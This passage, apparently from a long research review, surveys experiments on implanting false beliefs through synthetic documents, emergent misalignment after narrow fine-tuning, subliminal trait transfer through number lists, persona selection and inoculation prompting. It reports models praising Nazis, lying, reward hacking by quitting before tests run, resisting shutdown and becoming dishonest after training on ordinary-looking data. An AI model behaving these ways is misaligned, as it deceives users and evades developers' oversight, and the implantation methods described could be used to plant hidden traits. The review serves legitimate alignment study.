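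The adversarial probes were a stricter test because they were also trained on implanted claims. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used 20 non-implanted ordinary facts as well. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Because some implanted claims were true, a probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting what the model had learned from synthetic documents.

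### Absurd claims were the most fragile

The table summarizes how models trained on the synthetic documents did in three of the tests.

| Grade | Downstream tasks | Finding the error in a text that asserts the claim | Adversarial probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Usually used the claim | Usually missed it | Detected none |
| Event before the cutoff | Usually used the claim | Usually missed it | Detected 2 of 5 |
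| Subtle falsehood | Usually used the claim | Usually missed it | Detected all |
| Egregious falsehood | Used the claim less | Found it much more often | Detected all |

This kind of probe thus could not distinguish the most plausible claims from real knowledge. But when a probe could detect an implanted claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieved it. One probe relied on features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also on features for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text does, so the probe may have partly picked up on their vocabulary.

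The model with the implanted gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that implanted beliefs may be role-play or depend on context, and the model's belief in this law clearly did depend on context.

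Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B switched between the true and false positions while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

Slocum and colleagues also measured plausibility directly, by recording the probability that the original model gave the false answer in two-choice questions. Claims with a higher probability produced deeper beliefs, and this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Surprising claims therefore produced weaker beliefs, whereas surprising keywords had spread further in the 2025 experiment by Sun and colleagues.

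Models may believe absurd claims less strongly partly because of too little training. They usually began to adopt a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, they gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle claims and events before the cutoff, but scores on egregious claims were still rising. Egregious claims also needed more varied documents. When the researchers kept the number of training steps the same but used 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once, models believed the more plausible claims just as strongly, but belief in the "ignore below" claim fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions.

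The matching problem from the first section applies here. Absurd claims produced weaker beliefs than plausible ones for the same amount of training, but more training might make those beliefs stronger.

### Warnings that a text is false

Slocum and colleagues next put a disclaimer at the top of every training document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were untrue. The disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The model could recognize the documents as false when asked, but it apparently didn't apply that ability during training.

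One possible explanation is that the disclaimer helps only when the model already has a strong alternative belief. A model that knows the inverse square law well can learn to produce the cube law after a disclaimer and the square law elsewhere. It has much less prior knowledge to draw on when the claim concerns methane in Roman concrete. The researchers did not test this explanation.

An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. In one version, each training text was a conversation that began by telling the assistant that the claim was false but that it must act as if it were true. When the researchers tested the model without the instruction, it didn't believe any of the claims. The same kind of instruction at the top of a document reduced belief but didn't prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not its usual, truthful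 character.

A later paper, *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), supports the finding about disclaimers. It reports that models trained on documents explicitly labelled as fiction still come to believe the documents' central claims, and it proposes a separate trained module that edits the gradients to prevent this. Labelling a plausible falsehood in the training data therefore seems to give only weak protection against a model believing it.

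### Recalling a claim without believing it

A model could pass the keyword test in the 2024 experiment for thousands of steps without believing the facts. A result from Slocum and colleagues shows how recall and belief can differ. They asked models to guess something the models had recently learned, describing it as false in one version of the question and true in another. The models named the implanted subject about as often in both versions. Training had made the subject come up easily, but this had little to do with whether the model treated the claim as true.

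The researchers also tested the effect of variety by keeping the total at 40,000 texts and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to use the claim in related reasoning. The 2024 experiment also used paraphrases to teach its absurd facts, so its models may have had the same weakness.

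Results also differ on absurd facts, which Sun and colleagues found the easiest to insert and Slocum and colleagues found the hardest. The likely reason is that many of the 2024 keywords had no obvious competing answer, whereas the inverse cube law has to displace the inverse square law, which appears in a huge number of physics texts. Absurdity may therefore matter less than how much evidence the model has for a specific alternative.

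Running both sets of tests on the same models would settle most of this. An experimenter could write varied documents about each of Sun and colleagues' absurd facts, then measure both keyword recall and belief depth in models trained on them.

### Surviving an argument and surviving more training

The debates don't measure how durable the implanted beliefs are. A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so a model that loses an argument starts the next conversation unchanged. Further training does change the parameters, but Slocum and colleagues tested their models straight after implanting the claims, so their results don't show how long any of the beliefs would last.

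The challenges in these debates could also be mild. In a published example about the Kansas vote, the opposing model argued that a 52–48 result was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects, but never mentioned that voters had actually rejected the amendment. The trained model answered with details from its implanted story, such as high turnout in rural counties.

Stronger evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, belief in the implanted claims dropped substantially. But the original model, which had never trained on the false claims, was also easily swayed when the search returned the false account. The drop therefore reflects how models treat search results as much as it reflects the depth of the implanted beliefs.

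A model seems to resist argument against a claim better when it has been trained on the claim than when the claim is only stated in its prompt. Slocum and colleagues compared the two and found that models with the claim only in their prompt used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than plain prompting, but the model still gave up these beliefs more easily over several turns than beliefs from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

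To measure durability, someone would have to implant claims of all four grades, continue training on ordinary instructions for thousands of steps, and repeat the tests. The choice of later data would matter because a network seems to forget a wrong label quickly when later examples contradict it, as the previous section suggested. Ordinary training data contradicts the inverse cube law far more often than it contradicts a false result from one Kansas election. Absurd claims about familiar subjects could fade fastest for that reason alone.

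### Beliefs about what is right

All 24 claims were about matters of fact, so the experiment did not test whether the method works for normative beliefs about what is good or acceptable. Later experiments suggest that the method can change what a model says about such questions more easily than how the model acts.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models expressed different attitudes when asked directly about these subjects, but behaved no differently on practical tasks and loosely related questions. Other models, trained on liberal or conservative conversations, did show their new leanings on a task that measured gender bias, although the shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics. The two sets of texts differed in subject as well as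 form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form. Still, conversations in which someone expresses a preference may teach values better than documents that present a view as fact.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted normative belief would influence what a model learned next. The belief concerned reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program quit before any of its tests run. Models that learn to reward hack can also become harmful in unrelated ways, possibly because their pretraining data links cheating with bad character.

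The researchers tried to break that link in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. This was about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. The model then passed adapted versions of the behavioural tests of belief depth. It spoke more favourably of reward hacking, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it in debate.

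The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests let it succeed by cheating. Cheating did more damage to the model's behaviour elsewhere when the model had been trained on the documents, although the new belief was intended to reduce that damage. On an average of ten measures of harmful behaviour, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, while models without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. Some of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model behave worse on one of the ten measures, but the gap remained statistically significant without that measure.

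A second set of documents did steer later learning. These described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't make. After training on the documents and then reinforcement learning, the model gave many more answers to ethical questions that judged actions by their consequences. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning changed its answers much alone.

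Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. This fits the pattern across the plausibility grades, where claims with nothing to contradict were the easiest to implant. It also means that a model can pass the behavioural tests of belief depth while the older association still shapes what it learns. The belief tests came before the reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't measure how long the belief itself lasted. The two sets of documents also differed in more than novelty, and both experiments used one model and one set of programming problems. A developer with far more training text might still override the old association.

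## Small datasets that change a model's character

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant a single false claim, but a few thousand example answers, and sometimes fewer than a hundred, can change how a model behaves in conversations on almost any subject. Researchers often describe this as a change of persona, the character a model enacts, with its typical tone, beliefs and values. These experiments are therefore more relevant to values than the experiments on implanting facts. Their results are also difficult to fit with the hypothesis, because some of the datasets look ordinary to a human reader and others look meaningless.

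### Insecure code, old bird names and lists of numbers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers in which the assistant added security flaws without being asked to and without warning the user. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

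Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, put the share of misaligned answers at 20%, rising to 65% when the questions contained cues that recalled the coding tasks. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not the cause. (Nor did models trained on the flawed code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes, a control that the next section examines.)

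Training on bad advice has the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

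Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. This suggests that more blatant errors don't always have a larger effect. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent.

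All such percentages depend on the questions, the judge and the cutoffs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. The rates are most useful for comparing models within one experiment.

Training data can also change a model's character without containing anything harmful. Betley's team found that a model trained on outdated names for birds acted as if it were the nineteenth century. They also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When Dubiński and colleagues reran this training and used the format in new questions,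 the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally. The model had to combine many harmless answers, like the one about Wagner, to arrive at the character.

Lists of numbers can also pass on a trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love cats", have it generate number sequences, and filter out anything that refers to cats. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the teacher's responses without the instruction. They then ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

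*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often become more likely to give the teacher's answer or a related one. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues' *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) lists misalignment among the traits that models are known to have passed on through numbers, code or written reasoning.

| Data | To a human reader | To the model before training | What changes |
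|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Understandable and wrong | Unlike its usual answers | It gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects |
| Outdated bird names | Understandable, odd and harmless | Probably unlike its usual answers | It acts as if it lived in the nineteenth century |
| Number sequences | No meaning beyond the numbers | Probably not very surprising | It takes on the teacher's trait |

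The last row probably involves little surprise because the teacher is the same model with one extra instruction, so the student would already have assigned fairly high probability to most of the teacher's numbers.

### Who has to understand the example?

The hypothesis requires a schema-violating example to be understandable, but doesn't specify to whom. Number sequences aren't understandable to a human reader, but they might be to the student model, which started as a copy of the teacher and may pick up patterns that a person would miss.

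*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measured how strongly a preference for dogs passed from teacher to student in eleven versions of a small Pythia model, saved at different points in pretraining. In versions where the preference passed more strongly, the first number in the teacher's responses was more predictable. The preference apparently affects which numbers the teacher picks, though this correlation doesn't prove that the student learns the preference from those choices.

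Shuffling the words of a text destroys most of its regularities, while the numbers a teacher model generates keep theirs, though both may look meaningless. It would therefore be better to define an incoherent example as one with no regularity the model can use. This definition makes the hypothesis harder to test, because an experimenter can no longer tell by reading a text whether it is incoherent.

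How surprising the training examples are to a model is no better at predicting changes in its character. Dubiński and colleagues had five models write false answers to about 5,000 trivia questions, then ranked the five answers to each question by how surprising they were to the model about to be trained. This gave them five training sets with the same questions but increasingly surprising false answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned at similar rates whichever set it was trained on, between 18% and 25% when the test included an instruction to answer trivia questions wrongly as a game. The rate fell slightly as surprise rose. Surprise increased misalignment only in models that had also seen this instruction during training.

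However, every answer in all five sets was a lie, so the sets violated much the same expectation and may have differed mostly in style. The results suggest that making an answer more surprising adds little once it violates that expectation, but the experiment didn't compare lies with true answers.

### What kind of character would write this?

The leading explanation of these effects is persona selection, which Anthropic researchers set out in 2026. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, jokers and people from other centuries. Fine-tuning then strengthens whichever characters would probably write the training answers. The model also acquires those characters' other habits, even ones that don't appear in those answers.

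Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 99% weight to a helpful character and 1% to a malicious one. The helpful character would leave an unannounced security flaw in 1% of its programs, and the malicious one in 50%. By Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the weight on the malicious character from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. The model doesn't literally do this calculation, but training raises the probability of the flawed programs, and strengthening a malicious character is one way to do that.

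The result of this calculation depends on how much likelier one character is to write the example than another, which is 50 times in this case. Shuffled words are very surprising, but they give little evidence for any particular character because hardly any character would write them. A polite email also gives little evidence, since nearly every character could write one. Persona selection therefore gives a reason why violating examples might change a model's character more than congruent or incoherent ones. Surprise alone could not, because incoherent examples are very surprising too.

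The same reasoning could apply to the number sequences. If a cat-loving teacher were on average 0.1% more likely than an ordinary model to write each of 10,000 sequences, a single sequence would be almost no evidence of which model wrote it. But the teacher would be 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, times as likely as the ordinary model to write the whole set.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for the account inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that became more active after training on bad answers. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Artificially increasing its activity made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made misaligned models behave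 better. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. Obvious errors may therefore suggest a joking character more than a malicious one, which would help explain why they did less damage.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

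### Surprise along one trait

Researchers can use persona vectors to measure how far an example departs from a model's usual character. Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. To compute a vector, they record the model's internal activity when a prompt tells it to be evil and when a prompt tells it to be kind, then subtract one from the other (as described in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The result is a direction, v, that represents the trait.

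Chen and colleagues then compared each training response with the response the model would have given to the same prompt, and measured the difference along v:

trait gap = average over prompts of [ (activity on the training response − activity on the model's own response) · v ]

If the training responses average 1.7 along the evil direction and the model's own responses average 0.2 (invented figures), the gap is 1.5. A larger gap predicts a larger shift in the trait after training.

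The gap resembles surprise, since both depend on how the training text differs from what the model would have written, but the gap measures only differences related to the trait. A random serial number should have almost no gap along an evil direction. The story of the accounts from the first section would have a large gap along an honesty direction only if the model would otherwise have kept quiet about the mistake. An experimenter testing the hypothesis on values could therefore sort examples by this gap instead of by surprise. However, the gap predicts how far a trait moves and doesn't predict how long the change lasts.

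### A change of character or ordinary generalization?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 user prompts were to the bad training data, then fine-tuned the model on that data and scored how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to be more evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score. Before fine-tuning, the models showed almost no such correlation.

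The format of the data also made a big difference. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. These and similar changes cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A model that had learned only that the author is malicious should have been less affected by the format.

The paper's most direct argument compares fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted to be evil. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 across four fine-tuned models and only −0.08 across the prompted ones. But the prompted models varied widely. OLMo's correlation was −0.66, about the same as when it was fine-tuned, while Gemma's was +0.69. An evil persona can therefore also show up more on some subjects than on others, so the comparison doesn't rule out that fine-tuning produces one. The results do count against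 a version of the account in which one bad character takes over everywhere.

How strongly a model learns a behaviour also affects how far it spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or excessively flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. They found that the two rates follow roughly a straight line after a standard transformation:

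Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would also give them to about 31% of questions on the other subject. If its medical rate were 84%, its rate on the other subject would be about 50%.

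For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line. One exception was OLMo, in which unsafe sports advice spread to medicine much less than in the other models. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery, but only 67% for unsafe answers.

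Training only the last three layers of the network made unsafe behaviour spread less to other subjects than training the first three did, for the same rate of unsafe behaviour on the training subject. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.37 with the last three layers trained and 0.63 with the first three. Flattery spread to other subjects almost completely in both cases.

A wide spread may therefore only reflect strong learning. As with durability, a fair test of the hypothesis would first have to match how well the models learned the surprising and unsurprising answers.

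### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Ye and colleagues built a system to search for normal-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. It produced 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and responses, that made a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and talking as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset consisted of everyday questions and answers, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

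The researchers asked machine-learning researchers to read samples from 64 of the datasets and pick which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Chance was 50% because many datasets caused several behaviours and any of these counted as correct. When only the intended behaviour counted, they scored 21%, against 12.5% by chance. A leading AI model scored 86% on the first measure, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused.

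The side effects surprised people who read the data, but in the hypothesis "surprising" describes text that the model predicts poorly. Answers that look ordinary to a person might still have a large gap along some trait direction. Measuring that gap for all 6,575 datasets would be a good test of the hypothesis.

The collection also can't show how often ordinary data changes a model's character, because the system searched for cases where it did. The changes were often modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. Still, 72% of the datasets also had their intended effect on all five other models tested. The share was 53% for datasets whose effects AI judges failed to predict and 84% for those they predicted correctly, so effects that make sense to an informed reader seem to carry over to new models more reliably. Such side effects also occur in practice. Anthropic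 discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

### Reactions that imply a belief

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to teaching a disposition through ordinary examples. They wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves. These included being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites. Each belief had about 343 reactions, at most 1.2% of which contained words that named it.

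The researchers trained ten models on the reactions for each belief, then gave them a questionnaire about situations that the training hadn't covered. It included questions such as how they would explain an event, what they would notice and what they would do next. Each question had six possible replies, one per belief. The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

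The models didn't seem to depend on sentences that gave the belief away. When Wu and colleagues used only the half of the reactions that made the belief harder to guess, the overall effect was smaller, but it spread to the other kinds of question in about the same proportion. Mixing in reactions from another belief weakened the target belief more than mixing in neutral reactions. This fits persona selection, which depends on many examples pointing to the same character.

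The beliefs also changed the models' behavior. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" version chose it about three to six times as often as the "capable" version on factual questions that both could answer correctly. The training contained no factual questions, so this was a change in disposition.

None of this required a striking exception, only a few hundred reactions to late buses and similar events. However, Wu and colleagues didn't sort the reactions by how surprising they were to the model, and gloomy self-talk is probably unusual for a model trained as a cheerful assistant. They report that the belief persists, meaning that it kept 44% to 88% of its original strength when they gave the model another role. This tests whether the belief spreads to other roles, but they did not train the models further on other data, so the durability of the beliefs is unknown.

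### Reversing the change

Emergent misalignment affects a wide range of behaviour, but training on a little good data can remove most of it. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, despite being unrelated to code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to normal.

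The model retrained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on a different subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while retraining on the same subject comes closer to undoing the original training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how meaningful such quick reversals are. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice didn't misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Some of the apparent realignment may therefore have been a change of style. Their main experiments used one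 model and one subject, so they don't show that length also explains Wang and colleagues' result.

Training on much more good data did not fully remove the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After the full 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they were told to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the original coding tasks, 0.41% of their answers were misaligned. The model had never given such answers before the bad training. The misaligned answers were rare and came from only two of the eight test questions, but an ordinary safety test would miss them.

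### Wide spread and long life

These reversals seem to conflict with the finding that general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment. A model trained on bad financial answers can fit them by becoming harmful in general or only on the topic of money. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the model's parameters, and a stable one still fits after small disturbances to them.

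Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice, looking for a way to limit the training's effect on other behavior. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. They tested one model and one dataset, so other methods might still produce one.

A solution can be stable in this sense without being durable. It can withstand small disturbances, which push the parameters in no particular direction, and still be quickly undone by training on good answers, which pushes them directly against the misaligned behaviour.

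A bad disposition may be easier to remove when it affects many subjects. A model that is harmful on every subject will give bad answers about health, travel and cooking, so good examples on any of these subjects correct it. Ordinary conversation doesn't correct a habit that appears only with coding cues. This would explain why correct health advice could suppress misalignment learned from code, and why the misalignment that remained in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment was tied to the coding format. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

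If it is right, a good disposition that spreads widely should last longer, because most later training data would agree with it. The reversals therefore can't show how long deliberately taught values survive, which a later section discusses. They also don't show that the effects of violating examples fade faster than those of other examples, because no one in these experiments trained separate models on violating, congruent and incoherent examples of the same trait, gave each model the same further training, and compared what was left.

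## The same examples with and without an explanation

How a training answer affects a model's character may depend on the request that led to it. Jan Betley and colleagues tested this with the insecure code that had made GPT-4o harmful on unrelated subjects. They kept the assistant's code but rewrote the users' requests to ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. A model trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned.

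Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained this way still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original conversations, but hadn't generalised the habit to the rest of their behaviour.

Persona selection offers an explanation. In the previous section's calculation, one flawed program raised the weight on a malicious character from 1% to 34%. But if a teacher asks for flawed code, the helpful character would write it too. If both characters would do so half the time, the program is no evidence about which of them wrote it, and the weight on the malicious one stays at 1%.

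### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two teams turned this idea into a training method, which they called inoculation prompting. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then left the instruction out when they tested the model.

In one of their simplest experiments, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both habits. The table shows how often models trained with different instructions had one habit without the other when they answered new questions under a prompt that asked only for concise help.

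| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always write in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The training data contained no English answers in capitals, but the model learned to write them because the instruction had already accounted for the Spanish. When the test prompt didn't ask the model to be concise, the rate fell from 75% to 35%.

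The team then trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts removed almost all of the broad misalignment in each case. When tested without the instruction, the models still wrote insecure code, cheated on minor tasks or expressed odd tastes. Liking recorder solos is harmless, but Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats such answers as signs of bad intent, and that the instruction provides another explanation for them.

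Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on training data that taught a useful skill along with a bad habit.

| Model | Skill | Bad habit | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, Mixtral | Writing Python | Passing only the test shown | Pass only this test |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews | Giving high ratings to any review that mentions ambiance | Ambiance means a higher rating |
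| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user | The user's solution is correct |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies | Being rude | Write a very mean reply |

A suitable instruction weakened the bad habit in all four settings, and the model kept most of the skill. In the Python task, every training answer cheated, but with two of the four instructions, the trained Qwen model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had presumably learned the syntax and format from these answers without learning to cheat.

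### Which instructions work

An added instruction might help only because it makes the training prompts differ from the test prompts. Both teams tried to rule this out. Tan and colleagues compared four instructions on the insecure code. The "malicious, evil" instruction prevented misalignment, as did one saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error. An instruction with nearly the same wording as the second, but saying only that users often asked for code, did not prevent it, and neither did a meaningless string of symbols. In the Python task, Wichers and colleagues tried four unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, and these worked much less well than instructions to cheat.

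The instruction also has to describe the specific behaviour it is meant to reduce. When Wichers and colleagues told Gemma during training to praise the user, the trained model gave less praise but still agreed with wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" did reduce the agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

One of Tan and colleagues' experiments gives unusually direct evidence that an instruction's effect depends on what it means to the model. They first trained a Qwen model to speak German when told it was Alice and Spanish when told it was Bob. They then trained it on more German answers. The model began to speak German as Bob too if these answers came with an ordinary instruction, but kept speaking Spanish as Bob if they came with "You are Alice". When the researchers skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" did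 nothing to limit the spread of German. However, skipping that stage also meant that the model never learned that Bob speaks Spanish, so the comparison isn't perfect. In a similar experiment where Alice wrote in capitals, "You are Alice" limited the spread of capitals less well than a direct instruction to use them.

Their experiment on subliminal learning is harder to account for in terms of explanation. Training on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for owls raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. An instruction to love owls prevented this, but so did an instruction to hate them, while an instruction to love birds did not. Hating owls can't explain a preference for them, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more here than the meaning of the instruction. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

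### How much is left to learn

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a formula for what an instruction explains away. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Given the behaviour that training aims for, one can work backwards to the reward that would produce it:

reward for a response = β · ln [ target probability ÷ probability before training ] + constant

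β is the strength of the penalty, and both probabilities depend on the prompt. The logarithm measures the pressure on the model to change.

Suppose a response has a probability of 0.8 in the training data, and the model initially gives it 0.01 (all figures are invented). The pressure is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.01) = ln 80, or 4.38. If an added instruction raises the initial probability to 0.5, the pressure falls to ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = ln 1.6, or 0.47. The instruction therefore reduces what the model has to learn by almost 90%.

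Training with the instruction raises the odds of the response from 1:1 to 4:1. If training also quadrupled the odds on ordinary prompts, which don't include the instruction, the probability of the response on those prompts would rise from 1% to about 4%. Training without the instruction would have raised it to 80%.

Wichers and colleagues propose a similar rule, which predicts that the trait will change on ordinary prompts by k times the gap between its level in the training data and the level the instruction already produces. The factor k measures how fully a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it, and it was close to 1 in a test with GPT-4.1 mini. The rule implies that instructions that make the untrained model misbehave more should protect better. This held in four of five cases, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

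In the fifth case, none of the instructions made the original Qwen 2 model cheat, but they still protected it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that such instructions often fail to produce harmful answers before training, possibly because the models refuse. The theory doesn't easily explain these results, but they may not contradict it. If an instruction raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.00001 to 0.01, a researcher who samples 50 answers will probably see none, even though the pressure towards a target of 0.8 has fallen from 11.3 to 4.4. Measuring the probability of the training answers with and without the instruction would be a better test than counting bad answers.

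The formula also suggests why inoculation can block a trait that the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on empathetic, playful responses with an instruction to be playful. The model learned little of either trait, because the instruction also made its responses more empathetic. When they trained on playful, brief responses with an instruction to be brief, the model learned most of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. As a partial remedy, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes finding some examples that lack the bad trait and training on those without the instruction.

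Such overlaps may be common in real training data. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately added traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to about 5% of a standard dataset, and inoculation prompting reduced them. The original dataset also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. They could not get inoculation to reduce this effect consistently, so they dropped it from that experiment.

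### Two meanings of "makes sense"

Under the hypothesis, a surprising example has to make sense, which can mean either that the reader can understand its content or that the context explains why it happened. A program with an unannounced security flaw is understandable as code, but nothing in the conversation explains why a helpful assistant would write it. A teacher's request for the flawed code would explain that without changing how readable the code is. Scrambled text can't be understood, whatever comes before it.

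These experiments suggest that an example influences fewer other situations when it comes with an explanation. Similarly, people who could explain away the introverted lawyer kept their stereotype of lawyers, and rewriting false facts with the stepping-stone method narrowed the effect of a surprising word.

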